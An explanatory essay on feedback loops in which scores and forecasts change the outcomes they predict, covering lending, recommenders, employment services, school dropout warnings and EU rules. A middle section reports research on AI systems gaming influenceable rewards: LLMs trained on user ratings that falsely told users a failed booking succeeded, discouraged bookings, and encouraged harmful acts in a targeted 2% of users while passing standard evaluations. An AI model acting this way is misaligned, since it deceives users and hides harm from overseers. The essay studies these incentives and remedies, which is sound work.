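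The model covers only one round of lending. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how such systems behave over time, describes how the effect could build up. A bank might start by approving the same share of each of two groups. If one group defaults more often, its members' scores fall faster, and fewer of them pass the cut-off in later rounds. *FairSense* notes that the bank can move its cut-off but can't control how much a default lowers someone's score.

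A bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to (the "selective labels" problem), so it may underestimate how likely a group is to repay. It then lends too little to that group even by its own standards. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are more likely to help in this case, because the bank has been refusing more people who would have repaid.

### Can a refusal protect people?

Refusal can be good for the applicant. In the example above, someone with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average by getting a loan. For such a person, refusal may also be better than a loan at a high interest rate, which raises the payments on a debt they were already likely to struggle with.

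A profit-maximising bank will often protect people in this way without meaning to. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score, provided the chance of repayment it needs to break even is higher than the chance a borrower needs to avoid an expected fall in score. This is a reasonable assumption for a bank that loses the whole loan in a default and earns only interest when the borrower repays. It is less safe for lenders that charge very high rates. If a lender earned as much from a repaid loan as it lost in a default, it would lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers with a 50% to 67% chance of repaying would then be profitable, but their scores would fall on average.

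The model probably makes refusal look better than it is, because it assumes that being refused has no effect on a person's score. If a refusal lowered someone's score by 15 points, perhaps because they then fell behind on another bill, a loan would be the better option for anyone with more than a 60% chance of repaying, rather than 67%. A score is also a poor measure of whether someone is better off. A person may gain from a loan that pays for urgent car repairs and keeps them in work, even if they later miss a payment. Another may go without heating to repay in full, and their score will rise.

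## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for scores it can influence?

If a lender used software to raise its customers' credit scores, the software could succeed and still leave some customers worse off, such as a borrower who goes without heating to repay a loan. The same can happen with any system that is rewarded for a number its actions affect.

### Two people and one unit of help

Suppose a service like the one in the worked example has two clients but can help only one. Each client's score, again invented, estimates how likely that client is to comply.

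| Client | Score with help | Score without help | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

If the service helps whoever would score highest with help, it chooses B. B then scores 0.7 and A falls to 0.2, for a total of 0.9. Anyone checking the records afterwards would see one reliable client and one unreliable one, and would probably think the service had chosen well. If the service instead helps whoever would gain most from help, it chooses A, and the total is 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25.

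The second rule does better here, but it favours people who do badly without help. Suppose B resents being passed over, or works out the rule, and complies only 25% of the time without help. B's gain from help is now 0.45, so B gets it next time. A's compliance rate drops back to 0.2, and the total returns to 0.9.

The system may also be able to change what goes into the record. Suppose A scores 0.2 without help only because the service deducts points for complaints, and A would score 0.58 if nobody recorded them. A system that controls the service's website could move the complaints link to a page A never visits. If it then gave the help to B, the recorded total would be 0.7 + 0.58 = 1.28, which is more than 1.25. A would be no better off, and help would appear from the records to raise A's score by only 0.02.

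### What different objectives reward

The table compares three objectives the designers could give the system. The last row applies if the service counts only its current clients and A leaves for good after one round without help.

| Objective | If A gets the help | If B gets the help |
|---|---|---|
| Predict accurately (total expected squared error, lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Raise next round's scores (total) | 1.25 | 0.9, or 1.28 with the complaints link hidden |
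| Raise scores over four rounds (sum of each round's average) | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Accurate prediction favours B because A's behaviour is easier to predict at 20% compliance than at 60%. In the last row, helping A gives an average score of 0.625 every round. Helping B gives 0.45 in the first round and 0.7 in each later one, once A has gone. Over three rounds, helping A still gives a slightly higher total (1.875 against 1.85), so driving A away raises the total only if the system optimises its score over at least four rounds.

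A fourth objective is the welfare of both clients. A's complaint would then be evidence that A needs something, rather than a mark against A. Hiding the link would achieve nothing, because A would be just as badly off. But the service can't observe welfare directly. If it estimates welfare by counting complaints, hiding the link will raise the estimate, so hiding it would again be rewarded. The designers also have to decide how to weigh A's welfare against B's.

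### When a learner finds the shortcut

An objective can reward this kind of influence long before any system exploits it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what determines whether a system does so. They call it auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

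One test is a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting adds half a point to its score in the current round but takes a whole point off its score in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its current-round score, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, training has rewarded it for influencing future rounds, which the designers meant to exclude.

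With ordinary training, the program almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations now often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds were doing better when the procedure compared them, so it copied them. Some cooperation appeared even when the procedure compared learners after every round, probably because learners that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before.

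The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected what readers liked and whether they came back. Recommenders developed with population-based training became accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the simulation assumed that articles change readers, it can't show how much real articles change them. But it gives designers a reason not to assume that a strong system will behave like a weak one with the same objective.

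Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment every round, so that another learner would get the benefit of any change it made. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

### Changing what people want

A recommender can also make its users easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender that maximised long-run engagement pushed users with varied tastes towards the same narrow set of preferences. A short-sighted recommender did this too, though less strongly.

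Their remedy is to estimate how users' tastes would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, and to penalise departures from that baseline. On the resulting measure, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalty also discourages good influence, because someone who discovers a love of opera through a recommendation has departed from the baseline too.

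It is hard to say which influence is good, because a person's standards may change along with their tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's standards at the time, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third.

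Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would require the system to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Judging by his final preferences would leave the system free to change them. Similarly, after enough refusals Client A might stop expecting help and report being satisfied, and by A's final standards the service would have done well.

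Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each of them either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, the system then does nothing. The comparison doesn't prove that no better objective exists. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

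Users could instead try to steer the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who deliberately choose whether to open something but then stay longer than they meant to. An algorithm that maximises time spent will keep offering them tempting material unless they turn enough of it down, which means giving up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. Users who plan far enough ahead succeed, while the algorithm steers the rest towards its own objective. In the model, users don't have to plan nearly as far ahead if they can signal dislike with a little effort, such as an extra click. A complaint can serve the same purpose, unless people keep quiet for fear of losing points.

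### Training on users' approval

Chatbot developers can train a model on ratings from its users, such as a thumbs up or down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, mostly on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, a small model from Meta. In one test, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told them the booking had gone through.

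The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This resembles hiding the complaints link, since a user who never tries to book won't find out that the tool is broken.

In another test, the model held therapy-like conversations with simulated users, only 2% of whom gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's results on those tests but did little to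 reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

These models are now far less capable than the ones people use, and another language model simulated the users. The experiments show what this kind of training can reward, but not how often current assistants behave this way. The result for the 2% suggests that an average satisfaction score could be high even while a few people were seriously harmed.

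### Why honest forecasts may not pay

One alternative to rewarding a system for approval is to reward it only for accurate forecasts. Forecasters usually rely on a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports the probability they actually believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when the forecast affects the outcome.

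In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability of p, the actual probability of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table applies squared error to this formula.

| Printed forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected squared error |
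|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are correct, because the actual probability matches what the newspaper printed. But the AI gets its lowest error by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain. If the newspaper had printed 10%, the forecast would have been correct and the bank would probably have survived.

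Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast influences the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring it arbitrarily close to honesty, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rewards for accuracy then become extremely uneven. Accuracy might be worth millions of dollars to the forecaster at probabilities near two-thirds and only a few cents near a half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can get arbitrarily close to honesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules to discourage it in a model that includes audits.

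Ordinary retraining avoids this incentive, but the result can again depend on the first forecast. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above.

### Forecasting each decision separately

The system could instead make a separate forecast for each possible decision, like a lender that predicts default separately for each interest rate. For example, it could forecast that A will comply 60% of the time with help and 20% without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct forecast exists for each decision if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. In the paper's example, a forecast of many Covid cases may defeat itself by prompting restrictions, but separate forecasts of cases with and without restrictions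 can both be right.

Ordinary scoring rules still fail here, because the service sees only the result of the decision it makes. Suppose the system predicts that A will comply 20% of the time with or without help. The service then has no reason to help A, so it never tests the false prediction about what A would do with help. The system's expected squared error for A is 0.16, compared with 0.24 if it had predicted accurately and A had got the help.

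Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first ties the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out for the person making it, which requires knowing what that person values. The second scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which removes the reward for making people predictable.

Nobody can observe the true probability, but the squared gap between it and the forecast can be estimated without bias. Suppose two clients have the same true probability q and receive the same forecast f, and record each result as 1 for complying and 0 for not. If the results y₁ and y₂ are independent, (f − y₁)(f − y₂) averages exactly (f − q)². Under this score, the system gains nothing by misreporting A's prospects, but it isn't penalised either, because the false half still goes untested. The score also wouldn't favour printing 10% over 90% in the bank example, since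 both forecasts have a gap of zero.

### Short-sighted systems

If the system looked only one round ahead, it would no longer be rewarded for driving A away, but it would still be rewarded for hiding the complaints link, because that reward is immediate. Williams and colleagues trained their models on conversations with only one or two exchanges, and the harmful behaviour still appeared.

A short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. Clickbait attracts users immediately but gradually loses their trust, so a recommender that is rewarded only for the next click will keep showing it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

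*MONA* (2025) trains a system to consider only the immediate reward for each action, which includes a bonus when a human overseer judges that the action will be useful later. An overseer could approve of helping A because A is likely to stay, but the system would earn nothing extra from a long plan whose purpose the overseer couldn't see.

The service would probably lose some good plans for the same reason. The system could still win approval with a single misleading action, for example if the overseer judged its work by the number of complaints. *MONA* accepts single-step cheating, which should be easier to deal with, in exchange for reducing cheating that takes several steps.

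### Ignoring people's reactions

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for influencing people in particular ways. The designers choose something the system should not use as a means to an end, such as people's political beliefs or their willingness to complain. During training, they calculate the reward as if that thing were what it would have been under some default action. If the default is to leave the complaints link where it is, the system gets no reward for preventing complaints by moving the link.

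The method needs care when a person's reaction to being refused help is also the reason to help them. Suppose A complies less without help only because a refusal causes distress and withdrawal, and the designers exclude effects that work through those reactions. If the default action is to refuse, the calculation treats A as equally distressed with or without help, so help appears to do nothing for A. B's gain of 0.05 would still count if it came from something practical, such as a bus pass. The system would then help B and cause A's distress, even though it has no incentive to cause it.

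Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can remain, and say the method is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. That condition is doubtful for people who depend on a service. Also, when the effects that the method needs to separate take more than one step, experiments generally can't measure them, so the designers would have to trust a model of what causes what.

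### Predicting as if nobody will read the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest rewarding a forecasting system only when nobody sees its forecast. At random times, an automatic process hides the forecast and later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the forecast, but the system gets no reward. The system therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and gains nothing by influencing readers.

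The answers people do read may then be wrong. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and earned 7.8 when investors saw it. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

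A wrong forecast can still be useful as a warning. If A would get no help without a forecast, the system predicts 0.2, and staff who then help A will prove it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want self-defeating predictions. But staff who used the same number to rank A against B would help B.

The service would also have to make some real decisions without seeing the forecast, and the clients affected might lose out. It could not avoid this by getting the same forecast from a second system, because the first system would then be predicting what happens when staff have read the second system's forecast.

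### Weighing one person against another

If the designers choose welfare as the objective, they need a way to combine the interests of people who disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by how much of each feature its decisions deliver. A person's welfare is the sum of those amounts, each weighted by how much the person values that feature. This makes it fairly easy to find the decisions with the highest total welfare, and to set a minimum for each person's welfare. The minimum works by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it.

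In a test using 2,387 people's preferences between language model responses, maximising total welfare left some people worse off than choosing responses at random would have. So did the standard method of training on pooled human ratings. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

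Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider people who exaggerate, as client B might. Picking a person at random and following that person's preference gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. A and B would each choose themselves, so the expected total score would be halfway between 0.9 and 1.25, or 1.075. However, this rule ignores how much more A needs the help. The researchers prove that it can lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a few people have a strong preference and most people slightly prefer the opposite. The losses were much smaller in the four sets of real preferences they examined.

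The method takes people's preferences as given, so it does not determine which of Bob's preferences should count. It also requires an accurate measure of how much help matters to each client. A's complaint is some evidence of need, but B's silence is hard to interpret while the service deducts points for complaining. Silence would be more informative if the service stopped the deductions. But if the service also gave help to whoever complained most, B would have a reason to complain too.

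## How can the loop be detected and weakened?

An organisation can't detect the loop by checking whether its scores come true. A low score may match a person's conduct because the person is unreliable, or because the score kept them from getting the help they needed.

Acting on a model's predictions can expose some of its mistakes and hide others. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Those patients had done well because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, more of these patients would die than predicted, and somebody would notice. But if an employment service keeps people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment out of its best training courses, many will stay unemployed, as predicted, and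 the service may conclude that nothing could have helped them.

### What a log of past scores can show

To measure how a score affects people, researchers need a record of each person's score, which datasets seldom include. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when such a record is enough to work out how people would have behaved with different scores. In general it is not enough, because a model normally gives the same score to everyone with the same features, so the data don't show how those people would behave with a different score.

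Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service scores people by x, the share of appointments they kept last year, and gives more help to those who score higher. The truth is that

probability of complying = 0.1 + 0.5x + 0.3 × score.

Because the score equals x, the formulas 0.1 + 0.8x and 0.1 + 0.8 × score fit the data just as well. The first implies that the score has no effect, and the second implies that only the score matters. Collecting more data of the same kind would never show which formula is right.

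Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a log can be enough in three situations:

- **The scores vary at random.** If the service adds or subtracts 0.1 by the toss of a coin, two people with the same record can have scores 0.2 apart, and their chances of complying will differ by six percentage points. With about 1,100 people at each level, the service would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
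- **The scoring formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the features.** Suppose the score is x² and the researchers know that the direct effect of x is a straight line. Any curve in the data must then come from the score. The weak point is that they have to know this, since a curved direct effect would look the same.
- **The score takes only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk".** The outcome may then jump where the label changes, while other differences between people change gradually.

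They tested this on census records and used a formula to generate the reactions. In each of the three situations, a standard learning method that used the old scores as an input could predict outcomes under a new model. In other situations, including the old scores made its predictions worse.

The proofs also assume that a person's score affects only their outcome, not their other characteristics or anyone else's outcome. They therefore don't cover applicants who open new credit lines to look better, or rankings like Deliveroo's, where one rider moves up only if another moves down. Random variation is the most reliable of the three options, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to lenders setting interest rates at random. The South African lender that did so in 2003 was an exception.

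### People just above and below a cut-off

An organisation that uses cut-offs has already created something close to an experiment. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled students "high risk" if their score, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785, and recommended that schools attend to them first. Students just below the line are much like those just above it, so a jump in graduation rates at the line should come from the label and schools' response to it. If the warnings worked, students just below the line would graduate more often than those just above it, and the warnings would be self-defeating.

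Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, made this comparison.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

The warnings may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The study had data on about 215,000 students, but the comparison could use only those within 0.01 of a cut-off. The Wisconsin evidence that Farina and Perdomo cite for an abrupt change in graduation at a cut-off is therefore weaker than it sounds. The result also provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who were the main target of the warnings.

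Checking accuracy would have been much more misleading. Among White students with a score of about 0.35, roughly 80% graduated on time, a gap of 45 points. Most of that gap is more likely due to poor calibration than to the warnings, whose effect near the line was probably no more than 12 points. Someone who saw only the gap might conclude that the warnings had helped a great many students graduate on time.

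Nobody can say what produced the effect, if there was one, because no one systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the scores (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Some former students thought the labels did harm. One told The Markup that listing children as high risk meant "not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The estimates suggest a benefit instead, but they don't rule out a small harmful effect.

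A Danish study comes closer to measuring how people react to the score itself. Between 2015 and 2017, Denmark's employment agency scored newly unemployed people who filled in an online survey. Those it classed as high-risk saw a message saying that people like them had found it harder to get work. For some of them, the classification depended on whether they had passed a certain birthday, the 28th, 29th, 54th or 56th. Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen (2024), in *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling*, compared people just over these ages with people just under them. Six months later, those just over the line were seven percentage points less likely to be receiving unemployment benefit. But they had left for different reasons:

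| Group | Where the message mainly led |
|---|---|
| Younger men | Paid work, and for some, education |
| Younger women | Parental benefits, or leaving with neither a job nor another benefit |
| Older women | Paid work |
| Older men | Sickness benefits |

The agency's model predicted only whether someone would be unemployed for six months or more. Its records would count a prediction of long-term unemployment as wrong both for an older man who gave up looking and went on sick leave and for a younger man who found a job. Harmon and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they linked the survey to other government records. An organisation that wants to detect withdrawal needs similar linked records, since its own data may show only that the person has left.

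### Experiments from outside

Researchers can sometimes run an experiment without the organisation's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing search results before the user saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. More than 80 people used it over five months, for about 57,000 searches.

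Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%. The effects on Bing looked larger but were less certain, because participants seldom used it. A search engine that treated raw clicks as a sign of quality would rate the demoted page as worse, even though only its position had changed.

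The experiment puts a lower limit on performative power, which measures how far a firm can shift people's behaviour, because the firm could always make a more drastic change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that this reasoning holds only if one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The result is relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, a decision the EU's highest court upheld in 2024.

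The extension could not show whether lost clicks led to a lower ranking later, which is harder to test even for the owner of a search engine. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, a 2005 study, observed that earlier rankings permanently affect which pages are popular, so no later experiment can start without their influence. A housing office would have the same difficulty. It could measure how a refusal affects tenants this year, but some of them would already be angry about a refusal last year.

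### Predicting benefit instead of risk

Once an organisation knows that its decisions change outcomes, it can forecast the outcome under each decision. For example, a lender can predict default at each interest rate. Zezulka and Genin argue that such forecasts also help people who disagree about what is fair. They imagine officials deciding who should get job training. Some would give the places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training is wasted on people at high risk. Others would give the places to people at the highest risk, because those people need help most.

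A single risk score can't settle this. But suppose, with invented numbers, that training reduces a high-risk person's chance of long-term unemployment from 80% to 65%, and a moderate-risk person's from 50% to 45%. Both groups of officials should then choose the high-risk person. Zezulka and Genin report this pattern in Swiss records, where the people at highest risk stood to gain most from the best programmes but had been less likely to get a place.

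Job search counselling in Belgium seems to work the other way round. *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026), a summary from STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports that counselling speeds up the return to work overall but makes little difference to the people most likely to stay unemployed long-term. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of help. A course may give someone a skill that employers want, while advice on job applications will not. A service therefore has to estimate the benefit of each programme separately, and can't assume that spending on the people at highest risk is either the best or the worst use of its money.

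Suppose counselling raises the chance of finding work by one percentage point for people at highest risk of unemployment and by eight points for people at moderate risk. A service with 100 places would get about one extra person into work if it chose the first group and eight if it chose the second. But if it chose the second group and offered the first nothing, the first group would stay unemployed and their high risk scores would keep proving accurate. The researchers recommend combining estimates of risk and benefit, and finding different support for the people hardest to help.

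The main drawback of allocating help by estimated benefit is the data it requires. To estimate a benefit, the service has to observe similar people with and without the help, and its log may not contain such people if it has always followed its scores exactly. Wisconsin could not have made these estimates without finding out what its schools did. Allocating by benefit also gives some people a reason to do badly without help, like the client who began to comply less when the service passed them over.

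Another option is to stop scoring individuals. In Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts, and knowing a student's own test scores or absences added little once researchers knew the school and district. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well by school. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also make it clearer what to do. A student who shouts at a teacher couldn't lose priority for help, because students wouldn't be ranked individually. However, the rule would miss a struggling student at a successful school, and the researchers warn against assuming that it would work in states less like Wisconsin.

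### Lotteries

An organisation can also make some allocations at random. The lender in the credit example refuses everyone in a certain group because it believes 60% of them would repay, when the true figure is 85%. It could lend to 100 of them, picked by lot. About 85 would repay, which is far too many to be luck if the group's repayment rate were 60%.

If a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the lender would make as much as it earns from 25 repaid loans. But if its original estimate had been right, 40 of the borrowers would have defaulted, and it would have lost as much as it earns from 100 repaid loans. Those 40 people would also have a default on their records. The lender could limit the damage by drawing lots only among applicants just below its cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about people it had badly underestimated.

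A lottery has less of a downside when the organisation has a fixed amount to give. If a service has 50 training places and 100 people with almost the same score, drawing lots still fills all 50 places, and the service can measure the benefit by comparing the people who got a place with those who didn't. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* proposed that search engines similarly promote some pages at random, so that new ones have a chance to become popular. This worked well in its simulations across a wide range of conditions. People may also resent losing a draw less than being told they are unreliable, though this is a guess.

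### Old entries and complaints

Deleting old entries limits how long a bad record can hurt someone, and in Sweden it seems to have helped people find work. It is less effective when having a record leads to new entries. Suppose a housing office refuses urgent repairs to any tenant with an "abusive" entry on file, a tenant asks for two such repairs a year, and each refusal has a 30% chance of leading to another entry. If entries last three years, the tenant has to get through six refusals without a new entry to clear the file, and the chance of that is 12%. If entries last one year, the chance is 49%.

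Deleting old records can also make a different loop worse. In a simulation of policing in Oakland, patrols shifted towards one area faster when old crime records were removed. A police force with this problem would do better to adjust its crime records for where its officers had patrolled.

A more direct remedy for complaints is to keep them in a file that the scoring system doesn't use. The office could still answer them and warn staff about a tenant who has made threats. This would prevent the double counting in the housing example, but the scoring system would lose some information in cases where unreliable payers do shout more.

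Moving the complaints out of the scoring data may not be enough, because a model might learn to use other data in their place, such as the number of calls or the time since a tenant last answered a letter. An auditor could test for this by comparing the next scores of refused tenants who complained with those of refused tenants who didn't but had similar payment records. The office would have to keep the complaints for this test, even though it no longer used them for scoring. If the scores differed, the auditor would still have to check whether the tenants who complained had later behaved differently in some other way.

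### Human review

Having a person make the final decision, as organisations often say they do, weakens the loop only if that person knows something the score doesn't reflect and is willing to act on it. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders seemed to have useful knowledge of jobseekers' prospects beyond the risk score. The algorithm itself assigned only a small fraction of the people studied to counselling.

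Reviewers may also ignore the score. Denmark's employment agency showed caseworkers which jobseekers were high-risk, but most caseworkers said this did not influence their counselling, and Harmon and colleagues found no sign that it did. The score therefore changed jobseekers' behaviour through a message on a screen, apparently without any involvement from caseworkers. A rule requiring human review of decisions would not have affected that route. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a related warning from Cowgill and Stevenson that building social goals into a score can backfire if the staff who use it have other goals and ignore it.

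Even an attentive reviewer can repeat the system's mistake. The clerk who reads "fails to engage" in a tenant's file sees the same entry that lowered the score. To correct it, the clerk would need to know that the office had refused a repair shortly before the tenant stopped answering. Showing the refusal next to the entry would take little work. Having reviewers record a decision before they see the score would also help, because the office could then measure how often the score changes their minds.

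### European rules

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions feedback loops by name. If a "high-risk" system continues to learn after it goes into use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, managing workers, scoring credit and granting public benefits. The duty was originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for these uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

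The wording may leave gaps. A model that engineers refit once a year might not count as one that continues to learn. And if a tenant did shout, a record of it is accurate, so the office's next score might not count as a "biased output".

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Three of them are relevant to the loop:

- **Social scoring.** The ban covers scores for social behaviour or personal characteristics that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A housing office that uses housing records to rank repairs stays within one setting, so a tenant would probably have to show that the treatment was disproportionate.
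- **Crime prediction.** Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Forecasts for areas generally fall outside this ban because they score places.
- **Emotion recognition.** The ban applies at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It does not protect tenants or benefit claimants. The Act also defines emotion recognition by the use of biometric data, such as a face or voice, so detecting anger in a written complaint probably falls outside it.

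The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union or taking collective action. Deliveroo's ranking in Italy did neither, but strikers still lost their place because it counted absences regardless of the reason. The directive also entitles workers to an explanation and a human review of certain decisions, and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. A rider who only gets a later booking time may have less protection.

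These rules mostly govern the data used in a score and the decisions based on it. They do not require an organisation to find out how a person it refused to help would have behaved with that help. They also do little for someone who stops applying, because there is no decision to review.
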